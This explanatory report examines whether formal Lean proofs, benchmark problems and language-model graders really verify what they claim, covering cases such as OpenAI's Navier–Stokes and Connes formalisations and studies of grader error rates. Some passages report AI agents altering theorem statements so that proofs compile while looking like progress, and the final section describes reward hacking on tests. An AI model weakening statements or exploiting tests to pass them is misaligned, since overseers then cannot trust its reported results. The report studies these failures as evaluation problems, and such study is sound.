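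Finally, a theorem may rest on assumptions that contain most of the difficulty. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), a paper about the equations of fluid flow, comes with Lean proofs that have no unfinished steps and use only the three standard axioms. But the paper's library does not define the equations. Its theorems are about sequences and functions of time, and the equations enter only through the hypotheses. Some of these hypotheses are classical facts, but the crucial one, that a quantity called the defect is positive, is the paper's own assumption. The paper discloses this, but a reader who checked only the list of axioms would miss it.

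### Statements that change during the work

An AI system that has trouble proving a statement may change the statement. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents under human supervision formalised a theorem from quantum complexity theory in 63 days. One lemma needed a measurement close to a given measurement on the same mathematical space. An early version also allowed a trivial measurement on an unrelated one-dimensional space, so the proof compiled but was useless for the next step. Another statement equated a sum over the edges of a graph with a matrix formula, but an early draft defined the sum as that formula, which made the equation true by definition. In a third case, a lemma assumed that the object it was supposed to construct already existed.

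On 29 April, the main development contained only one explicit "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof, but 114 of its 283 target statements and definitions were still not fully formalised. The number of markers rose to ten when the agents restored the intended statements, then reached zero on 23 May. A falling count of missing proofs is therefore poor evidence of progress unless somebody also compares the statements with the paper. In the end, one of the original theorem's authors audited the main statements, and the team reviewed the definitions they depend on, down to Lean's basic concepts.

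Formalising proofs also exposed faults that readers had missed. Lu and colleagues corrected two conditions in the published theorem and several errors in its calculations. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, while formalising the paper, found gaps that several AI reviews had overlooked. But when the author compared the Lean code with the manuscript nine days after the work began, two branches of the main theorem still relied on hypotheses that the paper did not assume. Further work removed these hypotheses.

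### How common are these faults in Lean benchmarks?

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers on five collections of Lean problems that developers use to test AI provers. The checkers search for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions, unsafe axioms, and operations such as division by a number that might be zero. Before reporting a possible division by zero, a checker tries to prove that the divisor can't be zero.

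The checkers produced 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the collections, and Lean could verify a defect for 398 of them. The table shows one version of each collection.

| Collection | Problems | Warnings | Proven defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| miniF2F (version 2) | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| ProofNet | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

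The totals are not error rates, because some problems appear in several versions and some triggered more than one warning. ProverBench's high figure is also misleading, because all but nine of its proven defects involve an axiom in the problem file, which is a fault in how the file presents the problem rather than in the translation of the mathematics. Without those, proven defects amount to between 1% and 3% of the problems in each collection.

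That is a lower limit on the share of faulty statements. A checker can find the coinciding points in the olympiad problem because they provide a counterexample, but it cannot detect the missing equality case, because the shortened theorem is true and its assumptions are consistent. Somebody has to compare the Lean statement with the original problem to find such a fault.

Language models can help with that comparison, but they raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to check each of 92 labelled problems for six types of fault. The model found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its reports were correct. These figures and its overall accuracy of 54.6% imply that it found about 77 of 84 faults and raised roughly 240 false alarms. It was much better at spotting wrong definitions than mistranslated goals or premises.

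People can misjudge these cases too. A ProofNet exercise about linear maps assumes that a vector space is finite-dimensional, and its Lean version omits the assumption. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the assumption essential. However, the result also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which follows from Lean's standard axioms. The Lean statement is therefore more general than the exercise, and a proof of it would cover the exercise.

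Faulty statements can lower a prover's score if they are unprovable, or raise it if they are weaker than intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven defects. Two AI provers had solved none of the original versions, which were unprovable, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. An AI system called Aristotle solved Problem 124 in a database of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof. A surprisingly short proof of an open problem is a good reason to reread the statement.

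### What does the Lean code for OpenAI's papers prove?

OpenAI released 722 papers in October 2026, and Xena counts about 290 theorems in them with Lean code. In about 38 of these cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and Xena suspects that the company published some formalisations before they were finished.

These counts are approximate and not fully consistent. Xena also gives the share of papers with some Lean code as about 45%, which would be 325 papers rather than 290. The difference may arise because one figure counts papers and the other counts theorems. With either total, the main theorem is missing in roughly one case in eight. The three retracted papers had no Lean code, so they are not evidence about how faithful the Lean statements are.

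One of the 38 or so cases is a paper that claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its main Lean theorem is the paper's Corollary 5.4, a lesser result. Another paper claims a counterexample to one of Irving Kaplansky's conjectures about groups. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a published theorem would then imply that the group in the counterexample is "non-sofic", meaning that finite permutations can't approximate it in a certain way. The Lean statement doesn't include this consequence, so a reader who cares about it also has to trust the published theorem.

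Authors can make such gaps easy to see. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table that matches the paper's statements with the Lean theorems that prove them, and notes whether each is formalised as stated or in another form. For one theorem, the Lean definition requires at least seven connections where the paper requires five. According to the paper, this makes no difference because every graph it uses has more than seven. The title of Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* specifies which form of the conjecture the Lean code disproves.

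### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems is whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time, and the Institute will accept a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, breakdown never happens when no outside force acts on the fluid. Under C and D, it happens for some starting flow and some smooth outside force. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced proofs of C and D, with Lean formalisations by a system of AI agents.

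There are two separate questions about the Lean code: whether its theorem is the right one, and whether its proof follows the written proof.

There is little disagreement about the theorem so far. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) criticise the formalisation in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, but they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. Mejari and colleagues note that nobody had independently reviewed the result when they wrote. The theorem does not settle whether a fluid can break down without an outside force, and *The Positive Defect Problem* discusses how to search for such a case.

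Bastounis and colleagues object that the Lean proof departs from the written one. Their example is a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, GPT-6 Astra used the correct factorisation instead, and its proof compiled. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written argument is still wrong.

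They report two discrepancies in OpenAI's work. The first concerns an operation on functions of two variables. The paper claims that bounds on m + 4 derivatives of the input suffice to control m derivatives of the output, but the Lean proof needs m + 5. The paper's version appears to be right. Bounds on m + 4 derivatives make the component of frequency k shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|ᵐ, and the operation itself multiplies it by at most a constant times |k|, which leaves 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof reaches the final theorem with a cruder estimate, so the theorem doesn't depend on the sharper one.

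The second discrepancy is larger. The written proof uses a published theorem to bound a term involving the fluid's pressure. The Lean proof uses an easier fact and a different argument, which give a different bound. Bastounis and colleagues found that neither bound could simply replace the other. The agents may have changed the argument because the easier fact took less work to prove in Lean.

Neither example shows that the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no such claim. OpenAI's repository describes its contents as formalisations of the papers' "results", which doesn't imply that the Lean proofs follow the written arguments. A reader can rely on the formal theorem for the truth of statements C and D, provided that it expresses them correctly, but can't cite one of the paper's intermediate estimates as verified by Lean, because the kernel checked a different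 estimate. Bastounis and colleagues therefore recommend that written proofs with Lean versions go through ordinary peer review.

They also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop), which no algorithm can solve. Like Richardson's theorem about comparing formulas, this claim is about procedures that must work in every case, so it doesn't show how often the translation of an ordinary paper goes wrong.

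### The Connes rigidity conjecture

Mathematicians can construct an object called a von Neumann algebra from any group. Very different groups can have the same algebra. In 1982, Alain Connes conjectured that different groups always have different algebras within a class of especially rigid groups, known as ICC groups with property (T). On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample, again with a Lean formalisation.

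*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) reports that the result was in "an unresolved dispute" four weeks later, and that somebody had posted an audit of the critique's revision history. As with Navier–Stokes, the effect of an objection depends on which part of the work it targets. A gap in the written argument would leave the formal theorem intact. To undermine the theorem, a critic would have to find a fault in the kernel's check or show that a definition in the Lean code, such as that of property (T), differs from the standard one.

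The conjecture may be false however that dispute is resolved. In *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, Zhou (2026) constructs two different groups in Connes's class that have the same algebra, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* describes this work as independent of OpenAI's, but cautions against treating it as purely human confirmation. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalised mathematics, lists a formalisation of Zhou's counterexample as conditional, so that formalisation is not a full machine check of the result.

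OpenAI's formal theorem is stronger than Zhou's because it states that infinitely many different groups share one algebra. MathWorld explains that this would also answer Sorin Popa's 2013 question about whether only finitely many groups in the class can do so. Zhou's pair of groups doesn't confirm the stronger claim. After the original conjecture came to seem too broad, specialists separated out a narrower version for groups called higher rank lattices. Neither result settles that version.

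### How much does a reader have to check?

The length of a proof has little effect on how hard it is to check the statement. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but a reader can check a correct version of the two-line statement in a minute. The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis is similarly easy to check because it uses definitions that people had already examined in Mathlib.

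An independent statement written in advance is even better. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question from 1939 about when a map defined by polynomials can be reversed. Porto (2026) reports in *Beyond Correctness* that others formalised the counterexample within hours in both Lean and Isabelle, against a pre-registered statement of the conjecture. Nobody could have adjusted that statement to fit the proof.

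The classification of finite simple groups is at the other extreme. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem is that each one either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof in 2026. The theorem's statement takes about five lines, but its file imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. At one minute per line, reading them would take 93 hours. When Xena's author wrote about the proof in November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

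He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the code for one sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and therefore unprovable. This reasoning is persuasive for omissions, but it doesn't rule out definitions that are too broad. If the definition of an infinite family included groups that don't belong there, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove.

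Sometimes even stating a problem takes more code than that. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Clay prize problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, and it comes with no proof that could help check the definitions.

Authors can test new definitions by trying to misuse them. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes the formalisation of a result in geometry, which at first relied on several published theorems as assumptions. The authors had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend hours trying to prove a stronger result than they thought possible, or to find a counterexample to one of the assumed theorems. Either result would have revealed a fault in the code, though failing to find one does not prove that the definitions are right. They later replaced the assumed theorems with formal proofs, checked the main statements themselves,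 and spot-checked the rest.

### Faults in verified software

Software engineers have had a similar experience with programs with machine-checked proofs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, on randomly generated programs. One compiler, CompCert, had a formal proof that its central stages preserve a program's meaning. Other compilers made errors in those stages, but about six processor-years of testing found none in CompCert's.

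The testing did find faults elsewhere in CompCert. Some were in the unverified part that first reads the source code. Another came from the formal description of the processor, which omitted a limit on how large a number one instruction can hold. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but the real processor could not execute the resulting instruction.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. Most were in the code connecting the verified part to the operating system or network, and the others were in the specifications and verification tools. Testing the complete system can reveal such faults because it also exercises the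 parts that the proof assumes are correct.

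## Can a language model grade proofs and code as well as an expert?

Most proofs and programs are never formalized, so a proof assistant cannot check them. A language model can still grade them because it works from ordinary prose and code, as a referee or code reviewer does. Its accuracy is hard to compare with an expert's because most studies score it against experts' verdicts.

### How a model grader reaches a verdict

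Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, describe ProofAutoGrader, which Google DeepMind built to mark solutions to olympiad problems. It gives the model Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt with five parts:

- a general marking scheme, with 7 points for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for substantial partial progress and 0 for anything less
- the problem
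- a reference solution, which the model must assume is correct
- guidelines for marking this particular problem, which override the general scheme
- the proof to be marked

An operator prompts the model to verify every step and to watch for solutions that only look correct. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a mark in a fixed format, which a program extracts. The operator can also collect several verdicts, from one model or from different ones, and accept a proof if most of them, or only if all of them, are favourable.

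The result is still a judgment, because the model can mark an invalid step as valid. One solution that misled ProofAutoGrader established that a ≥ b and a ≥ c, then concluded that b ≥ c. A proof assistant's kernel would have rejected that step, because the conclusion is false when, for example, a is 10, b is 2 and c is 7.

ProofAutoGrader can also give marks that are too low. Another solution used an approach that the reference solution and guidelines did not cover, and its key lemma omitted a condition that was easy to supply. A human marker gave it 6 points out of 7, but ProofAutoGrader treated the whole solution as wrong. Luong and colleagues report that the grader's marks are generally too high, though. They used human marks for their main results on proofs and recommend that people check individual grades.

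### Accurate averages, inaccurate verdicts

Luong and colleagues compared ProofAutoGrader with human experts on 840 solutions, from 14 public models answering 60 problems each. The models' average marks from ProofAutoGrader and from the experts had a correlation of 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones. Across 170 internal systems tested on the harder problems, the correlation was 0.87.

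These figures show that the grader ranks models well, but a correlation between averages is little evidence that its individual verdicts are correct. If three models each wrote ten proofs, and the grader rejected two sound proofs and accepted two unsound ones from each model, it would still count the right number of sound proofs for every model, even though 12 of its 30 verdicts were wrong.

| Model | Sound proofs | Sound proofs rejected | Unsound proofs accepted | Total accepted |
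|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

For each model, the number of proofs the grader accepts equals the number that are sound, so the two counts correlate perfectly. But 12 of the grader's 30 verdicts are wrong, and both proofs it accepts from model A are unsound.

On the 840 real solutions, ProofAutoGrader's most common mistake was confusing incorrect solutions with partially correct ones. Both kinds fail, so these mistakes would not change which proofs pass.

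Luong and colleagues also had models sort 1,000 individual solutions into four grades without a reference solution or marking guidelines. The best model, OpenAI's o3, was right 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, since the grades were about equally common. This shows that a grader can look much less impressive when researchers count single verdicts, though it doesn't estimate the accuracy of ProofAutoGrader, which gets more information.

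### Agreement with human markers

Pass-or-fail verdicts are easier to compare. Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, or 90.8% when they took the majority verdict of five attempts. Human markers agreed with each other 90.4% of the time. They conclude that language models are "human level judges".

All three figures measure agreement with a human marker, not accuracy. If each person errs on 5% of proofs, as the human agreement rate implies, and GPT-5's errors are independent of theirs, GPT-5's accuracy would be about 94% with one attempt and 95% with five, compared with about 95% for a single human marker. With only 292 proofs, the estimate for GPT-5 could be off by nearly four percentage points in either direction, so the study can't show which is better. The human agreement rate also comes from a different,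 though similar, sample of proofs.

GPT-5's errors may not be independent of the human markers' errors. Partway through the project, the markers began to see summaries of possible problems written by another OpenAI model, o4-mini. Their agreement with o4-mini's verdicts did not change significantly, but this doesn't rule out mistakes shared by the markers and GPT-5.

Models were often worse at grading their own proofs than those of other models. o3 graded 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with at least 84.8% of the proofs from each of three other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini also did worst on their own proofs, but Qwen3 did not. A misconception that leads a model to make a mistake may also keep it from noticing the mistake later.

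Giving the graders official solutions did not help much. GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0%, and no other model's accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount. Many of the graders' mistakes therefore probably came from misreading the argument rather than from lacking a correct solution.

In the undergraduate study by Gohr and colleagues, the automated system that roughly matched the human markers was the best of 40 combinations of model and procedure, all tested on the same 65 answers. The researchers had also used 32 of the questions to develop their prompts. For both reasons, the system's results look better than they would on new work.

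The winning combination, which used GPT-4.1, also failed all five questions in a separate set of harder tests. One question asked for a proof that infinitely many multiples of 6 are the sum of two primes. The submitted proof started from the fact that every prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, so at least one of these two groups of primes must be infinite. Adding 5 to each prime in the first group, or 7 to each prime in the second, gives a multiple of 6.

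This is correct, but GPT-4.1 called it unjustified and suggested using primes that leave a remainder of 3. It claimed there are infinitely many, but 3 is the only one. In this procedure, the model writes a marking scheme before it reads the answer, and GPT-4.1's scheme already contained the bad suggestion. GPT-5 and o4-mini recognised that the proof was sound, but each did well on only two of the five questions.

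### Which models are lenient, and where?

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on more advanced mathematics. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems at upper-undergraduate and early graduate level. Human experts, 48 in all, marked work in their own fields. Where possible, two experts marked each problem, and a third settled disagreements. Seven models then marked the same proofs.

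The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table compares three of the models with the experts. The rejection rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are calculated from the other published figures.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Unsound proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

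DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', only 4.5 points higher. But in 1,000 proofs with these rates, it would accept 128 unsound proofs and reject 83 sound ones, misjudging 21% of the total. Its pass rate would still be close to the experts' because the two kinds of error largely cancel, as in the invented example.

GPT-5.2 Pro graded about 82% of the proofs correctly, a lower share than GPT-5 managed on the Open Proof Corpus, although it is the newer model. The higher share of sound proofs doesn't explain this, because if only 36% had been sound, as in the Open Proof Corpus test, GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates would have made it right just 73% of the time. More advanced mathematics is a likelier reason. The proofs also came from stronger models, whose errors may have been harder to spot.

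Leniency also depended on the field. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick marked combinatorics proofs 0.36 higher than the experts on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max marked them 0.30 higher. Proofs in combinatorics often have to construct a new object, and an argument can look rigorous even if the construction fails. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 marked 0.14 lower than the experts and Grok 4 marked 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept standard calculations with routine steps left out, while these models deduct marks for the omissions. Applying the same correction for leniency to every field would therefore make the marks worse in some of them.

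Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick also tended to give slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

More detailed instructions may not solve these problems. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second marking scheme that penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof. Its marks correlated with the experts' at 0.67 under this scheme and 0.69 under the original. The experts had used only the original, so if GPT-5.2 Pro had followed the stricter scheme closely, its marks should have moved further from theirs.

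### Majority and unanimous votes

Several verdicts on the same proof can be combined in different ways. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive models mark the 1,000 solutions that Luong and colleagues had released. Each model was given a reference solution, and a mark of 6 or 7 counted as a pass. Human experts had passed 341 solutions and failed 659. The counts in the table were calculated from the published rates.

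| Rule for accepting a proof | Failing proofs accepted, of 659 | Passing proofs rejected, of 341 | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three models pass it | 107 (16%) | 30 (9%) | 86.3% |
| All three models pass it | 45 (7%) | 76 (22%) | 87.9% |

Requiring unanimity means accepting fewer proofs, which prevented 62 wrong acceptances but caused 46 additional wrong rejections. Unanimity is the better rule unless a wrong rejection matters more than about 1.3 times as much as a wrong acceptance. Grayzel predicted that unanimity would also agree with the experts most often on the 600 solutions not used to develop the method, but it only tied with majority voting there. The same trade-off appeared on a second collection of 435 proofs.

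Voting works less well than it would if the models erred independently. Individually, the three models accepted 63, 120 and 183 of the failing proofs. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted the same failing proof about three times, but they did so 45 times. Some of this overlap comes from the marking scale. Experts had given 32 of the 45 proofs a mark of 4 or 5, which the models could not choose, so they had to round down to 1 or up to 6. Some failing proofs are also harder to detect than others.

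A much cheaper model agreed with the experts about as often as more expensive ones. On a sample of 200 solutions, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts 85.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs, at about a hundredth of Opus's price. This may be partly because the experts' own marks contain errors, which would limit how often any accurate grader could agree with them.

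### Judging code by reading it

Researchers can check a model's grading of code against test results instead of a person's opinion. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight models to judge 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, some written by people and some by the models. Each model saw the function and a description of the task, but no reference solution or test results. The best grader, GPT-4-turbo, judged 50% of the incorrect functions to be correct.

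Crupi and colleagues first excluded 59 tasks whose reference solution failed the tests, and another 27 whose tests passed a function that did nothing useful. Some of the remaining tests may also have been faulty, so a few of GPT-4-turbo's apparent mistakes may have been correct verdicts.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, gave newer models a harder task. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, and Dong kept 110 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and 150 that passed both. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then read each function, its specification and the visible tests, and decided whether to block the function.

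A language model auditor caught 10.7% of the defective functions in a single reading. When a function had to pass all eight readings to be accepted, the auditor rejected 30.0% of the defective functions and 16.0% of the correct ones. If every defect had the same 10.7% chance of being caught at each independent reading, eight readings would have caught about 60%. They caught only half as many, so the auditor must have been much less likely to notice some defects than others. Combining 20 readings from three groups of models caught 48.2% of the defective functions but also flagged 36.0% of the correct ones.

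Many of the missed defects may have been impossible to identify from the specification. The first three groups of models missed 57 defective functions completely. Two model raters judged that the specification did not settle what the hidden tests required for 44 of those functions. A careful human reader might have passed them too. This evidence is weak because Dong classified the cases after seeing the results, and one of the raters was the AI agent that had run the experiments.

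A model grader's error rates depend on the prompt as well as the model. In a smaller comparison of 56 defective functions, the auditor flagged 10 with the original prompt and 25 when one added sentence told it to look for behaviour the visible tests did not cover. In another experiment, the auditor reviewed individual steps of scientific programs. When the prompt opened with the whole research problem, eight readings flagged 87.7% of the defective steps and 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes because a correct step did not solve the whole problem. Rewriting the prompt to focus on the step reduced these figures to 72.8% and 36.0%.

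### OpenAI's critic model

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, compared human reviewers with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques of code. To create training examples, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had found it during a review.

CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, human judges preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the model reported more false problems than the contractors did. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false problems than it did.

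This result differs from that of the 2025 review experiment by Rosalia Tufano and colleagues, in which an AI-written review did not help experts find a larger number of serious problems. The difference may be due to CriticGPT's special training for the task, as well as the different kinds of code and reviewers.

### Could these studies have shown a model beating an expert?

A fair comparison between a language model and human experts requires a standard of correctness that does not depend on the experts, and both must grade the same work. The table compares the studies on these two conditions.

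| Study | What counted as correct | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Luong and colleagues | Experts' marks | Experts were the standard |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Experts' verdicts | Agreement between experts, on a different sample |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | Experts' marks, with a third expert for disputes | Experts were the standard |
| Gohr and colleagues | Marks reconciled from two people | Agreement between the same two people |
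| Grayzel | Experts' marks | A model re-marked 40 disputed proofs |
| Crupi and colleagues | Tests | None for correctness of code |
| Dong | Hidden tests | None |
| OpenAI's critic study | Planted bugs, and human ratings for natural ones | Contractors reviewed code too |

Only OpenAI's critic study meets both conditions, because it used planted bugs. It supports the claim that the model found more of those bugs than the contractors did. It doesn't show that the model would outperform a project's maintainers, who know their code far better, or that its overall verdicts were more accurate when false alarms are counted.

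The Open Proof Corpus could support the claim that models grade roughly as well as human markers, but not that they grade better. Under Xu and colleagues' method, a model must agree with the combined human verdict more than 97.6% of the time to count as better than the average marker, and GPT-5 reached 90.8%.

Grayzel's disputed proofs weakly suggest that inexpensive graders may be close to the human experts in accuracy. GPT-5.5 re-marked 40 of the 121 proofs on which the unanimous rule and the experts disagreed, without seeing either verdict. It agreed with the experts on 22 and with the graders on 18. If its marks are correct, adjusting for the mix of disputes in the full set gives about 62 errors by the graders and 59 by the experts. But the sample is small, and GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as other language models. Many of the disputes were also about how much detail an olympiad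 proof needs, which is partly a matter of convention.

Researchers could test experts and proof graders more directly by planting errors in proofs, or by altering theorems to make them false, so that any supposed proof must contain a mistake.

### Do the results apply to models in late 2026?

The error rates of older models are poor estimates for current ones. GPT-4-turbo, which had a 50% wrong-acceptance rate, is several generations old, and even GPT-5.2 Pro is no longer a leading model. Current models solve much harder problems and are probably also better at grading routine proofs, although Dekoninck and colleagues' test with official solutions suggests that grading a proof takes more than knowing how to solve the problem.

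Dong's study includes GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models. With four readings each, Astra caught 11.5 percentage points more of the defective functions than GPT-5.6 Terra, while flagging about the same share of correct ones. Terra caught 30.0% with eight readings and cannot have caught more with four, so Astra caught at most about 42%. A leading model in late 2026 therefore still missed more than half of these defects, though some of them may depend on requirements missing from the specification.

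The evidence on grading proofs is older. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest models in these proof-marking studies, did no better than a much cheaper grader. The proofs that need marking have also changed since most of these studies, because stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes. A new grader could be more accurate than GPT-5.2 Pro on the QEDBench proofs and still accept a large share of the unsound proofs that current models write.

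## Does the comparison hold when work is optimised to pass the check?

Most of the error rates in earlier sections come from ordinary submissions, where a person or model tried to solve a problem and a check or reviewer judged the attempt. AI developers also let a system make many attempts and keep one that passes, or train a model on the verdicts so that it passes more often. Either practice can greatly increase the share of accepted work that is wrong, even if the check stays the same.

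### Keeping whatever passes

Suppose a system makes independent attempts at a programming task and submits the first one that passes the tests. Of every 1,000 attempts, 100 are correct, and 10 are wrong but pass. If the tests accept every correct attempt, the submission is wrong 10 times in 110, or about 9% of the time. On a harder task, only one attempt in 1,000 is correct, and 10 are again wrong but pass. The submission is then wrong 10 times in 11, or about 91% of the time.

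| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts, of 1,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Wrong attempts that pass, of 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Attempts on which the tests are right | 99% | 99% |
| Average number of attempts until one passes | 9 | 91 |
| Submissions that are wrong | 9% | 91% |

The tests wrongly accept about 1% of the incorrect attempts at either task, so only the base rate differs, as in the earlier comparison of two batches. Unless the system reports the number of attempts, a user who sees a program that passed its tests can't tell which situation produced it.

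In general, let p be the share of attempts that are correct, c the probability that the check accepts a correct attempt, and f its wrong-acceptance rate. Then

share of accepted work that is wrong = f(1 − p) / [cp + f(1 − p)].

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so making more attempts can't reduce the share of wrong submissions. If f is zero, wrong rejections only cause delay, because the system can keep trying until a correct attempt passes. Otherwise, they also increase the share of wrong submissions. If the tests rejected half of the correct attempts on the easier task, about 17% of submissions would be wrong instead of 9%.

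A human reviewer with the same error rates would produce the same results. But few people would pay a reviewer to read 91 attempts at one task, whereas running tests 91 times costs very little. People therefore tend to use automated checks on many attempts at the same task, where wrong acceptances do the most harm.

### When should a system stop trying?

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), using HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of short Python problems. They selected solutions with each benchmark's original tests, then checked whether those solutions were correct with its much larger EvalPlus suite. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts couldn't match the accuracy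 of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

The share of wrong solutions also grew with the number of attempts, which is surprising if each attempt is independent. This happens because problems differ in difficulty. Easy problems usually pass within a few attempts, so later attempts are probably on hard ones.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In the model, 58% of problems are easy, and 87% of attempts at them are correct. The other 42% are hard, and only 13% of attempts at them are correct. The tests accept every correct solution and 25% of incorrect ones. These figures imply the following probabilities:

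| Attempt that passes first | Problem is hard, before this attempt | Solution is wrong, if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |

With further attempts, the last column approaches 63%. If a wrong solution does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, because anything that passes on the third is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong solution does ten times as much harm, the system shouldn't try at all.

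The measured results were similar. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown, even with no penalty for making more attempts. For some model families the share of wrong solutions rose much more slowly, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. These models are now old, and HumanEval is easy for current ones, but the same arithmetic applies to any task that a current system rarely solves.

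*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that research on repeated sampling had largely ignored the check's errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that when a system makes N attempts and submits a random one from those that passed, wrong acceptances reduce its success rate by at most N times the average wrong-acceptance rate. At a wrong-acceptance rate of 1%, a system that makes five attempts therefore loses at most five percentage points, while larger numbers of attempts run into the ceiling.

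Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as an exception to this ceiling. That holds if the formal statement matches the intended claim and the checker's kernel has no bug that the search could find.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

The wrong solutions discussed so far passed by accident. A model can also pass by exploiting weaknesses in the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. This raises the wrong-acceptance rate itself. If 200 of the 1,000 attempts at the easier task were wrong but passed, instead of 10, two thirds of the submissions would be wrong. An error rate measured only on accidental mistakes would not reflect this increase.

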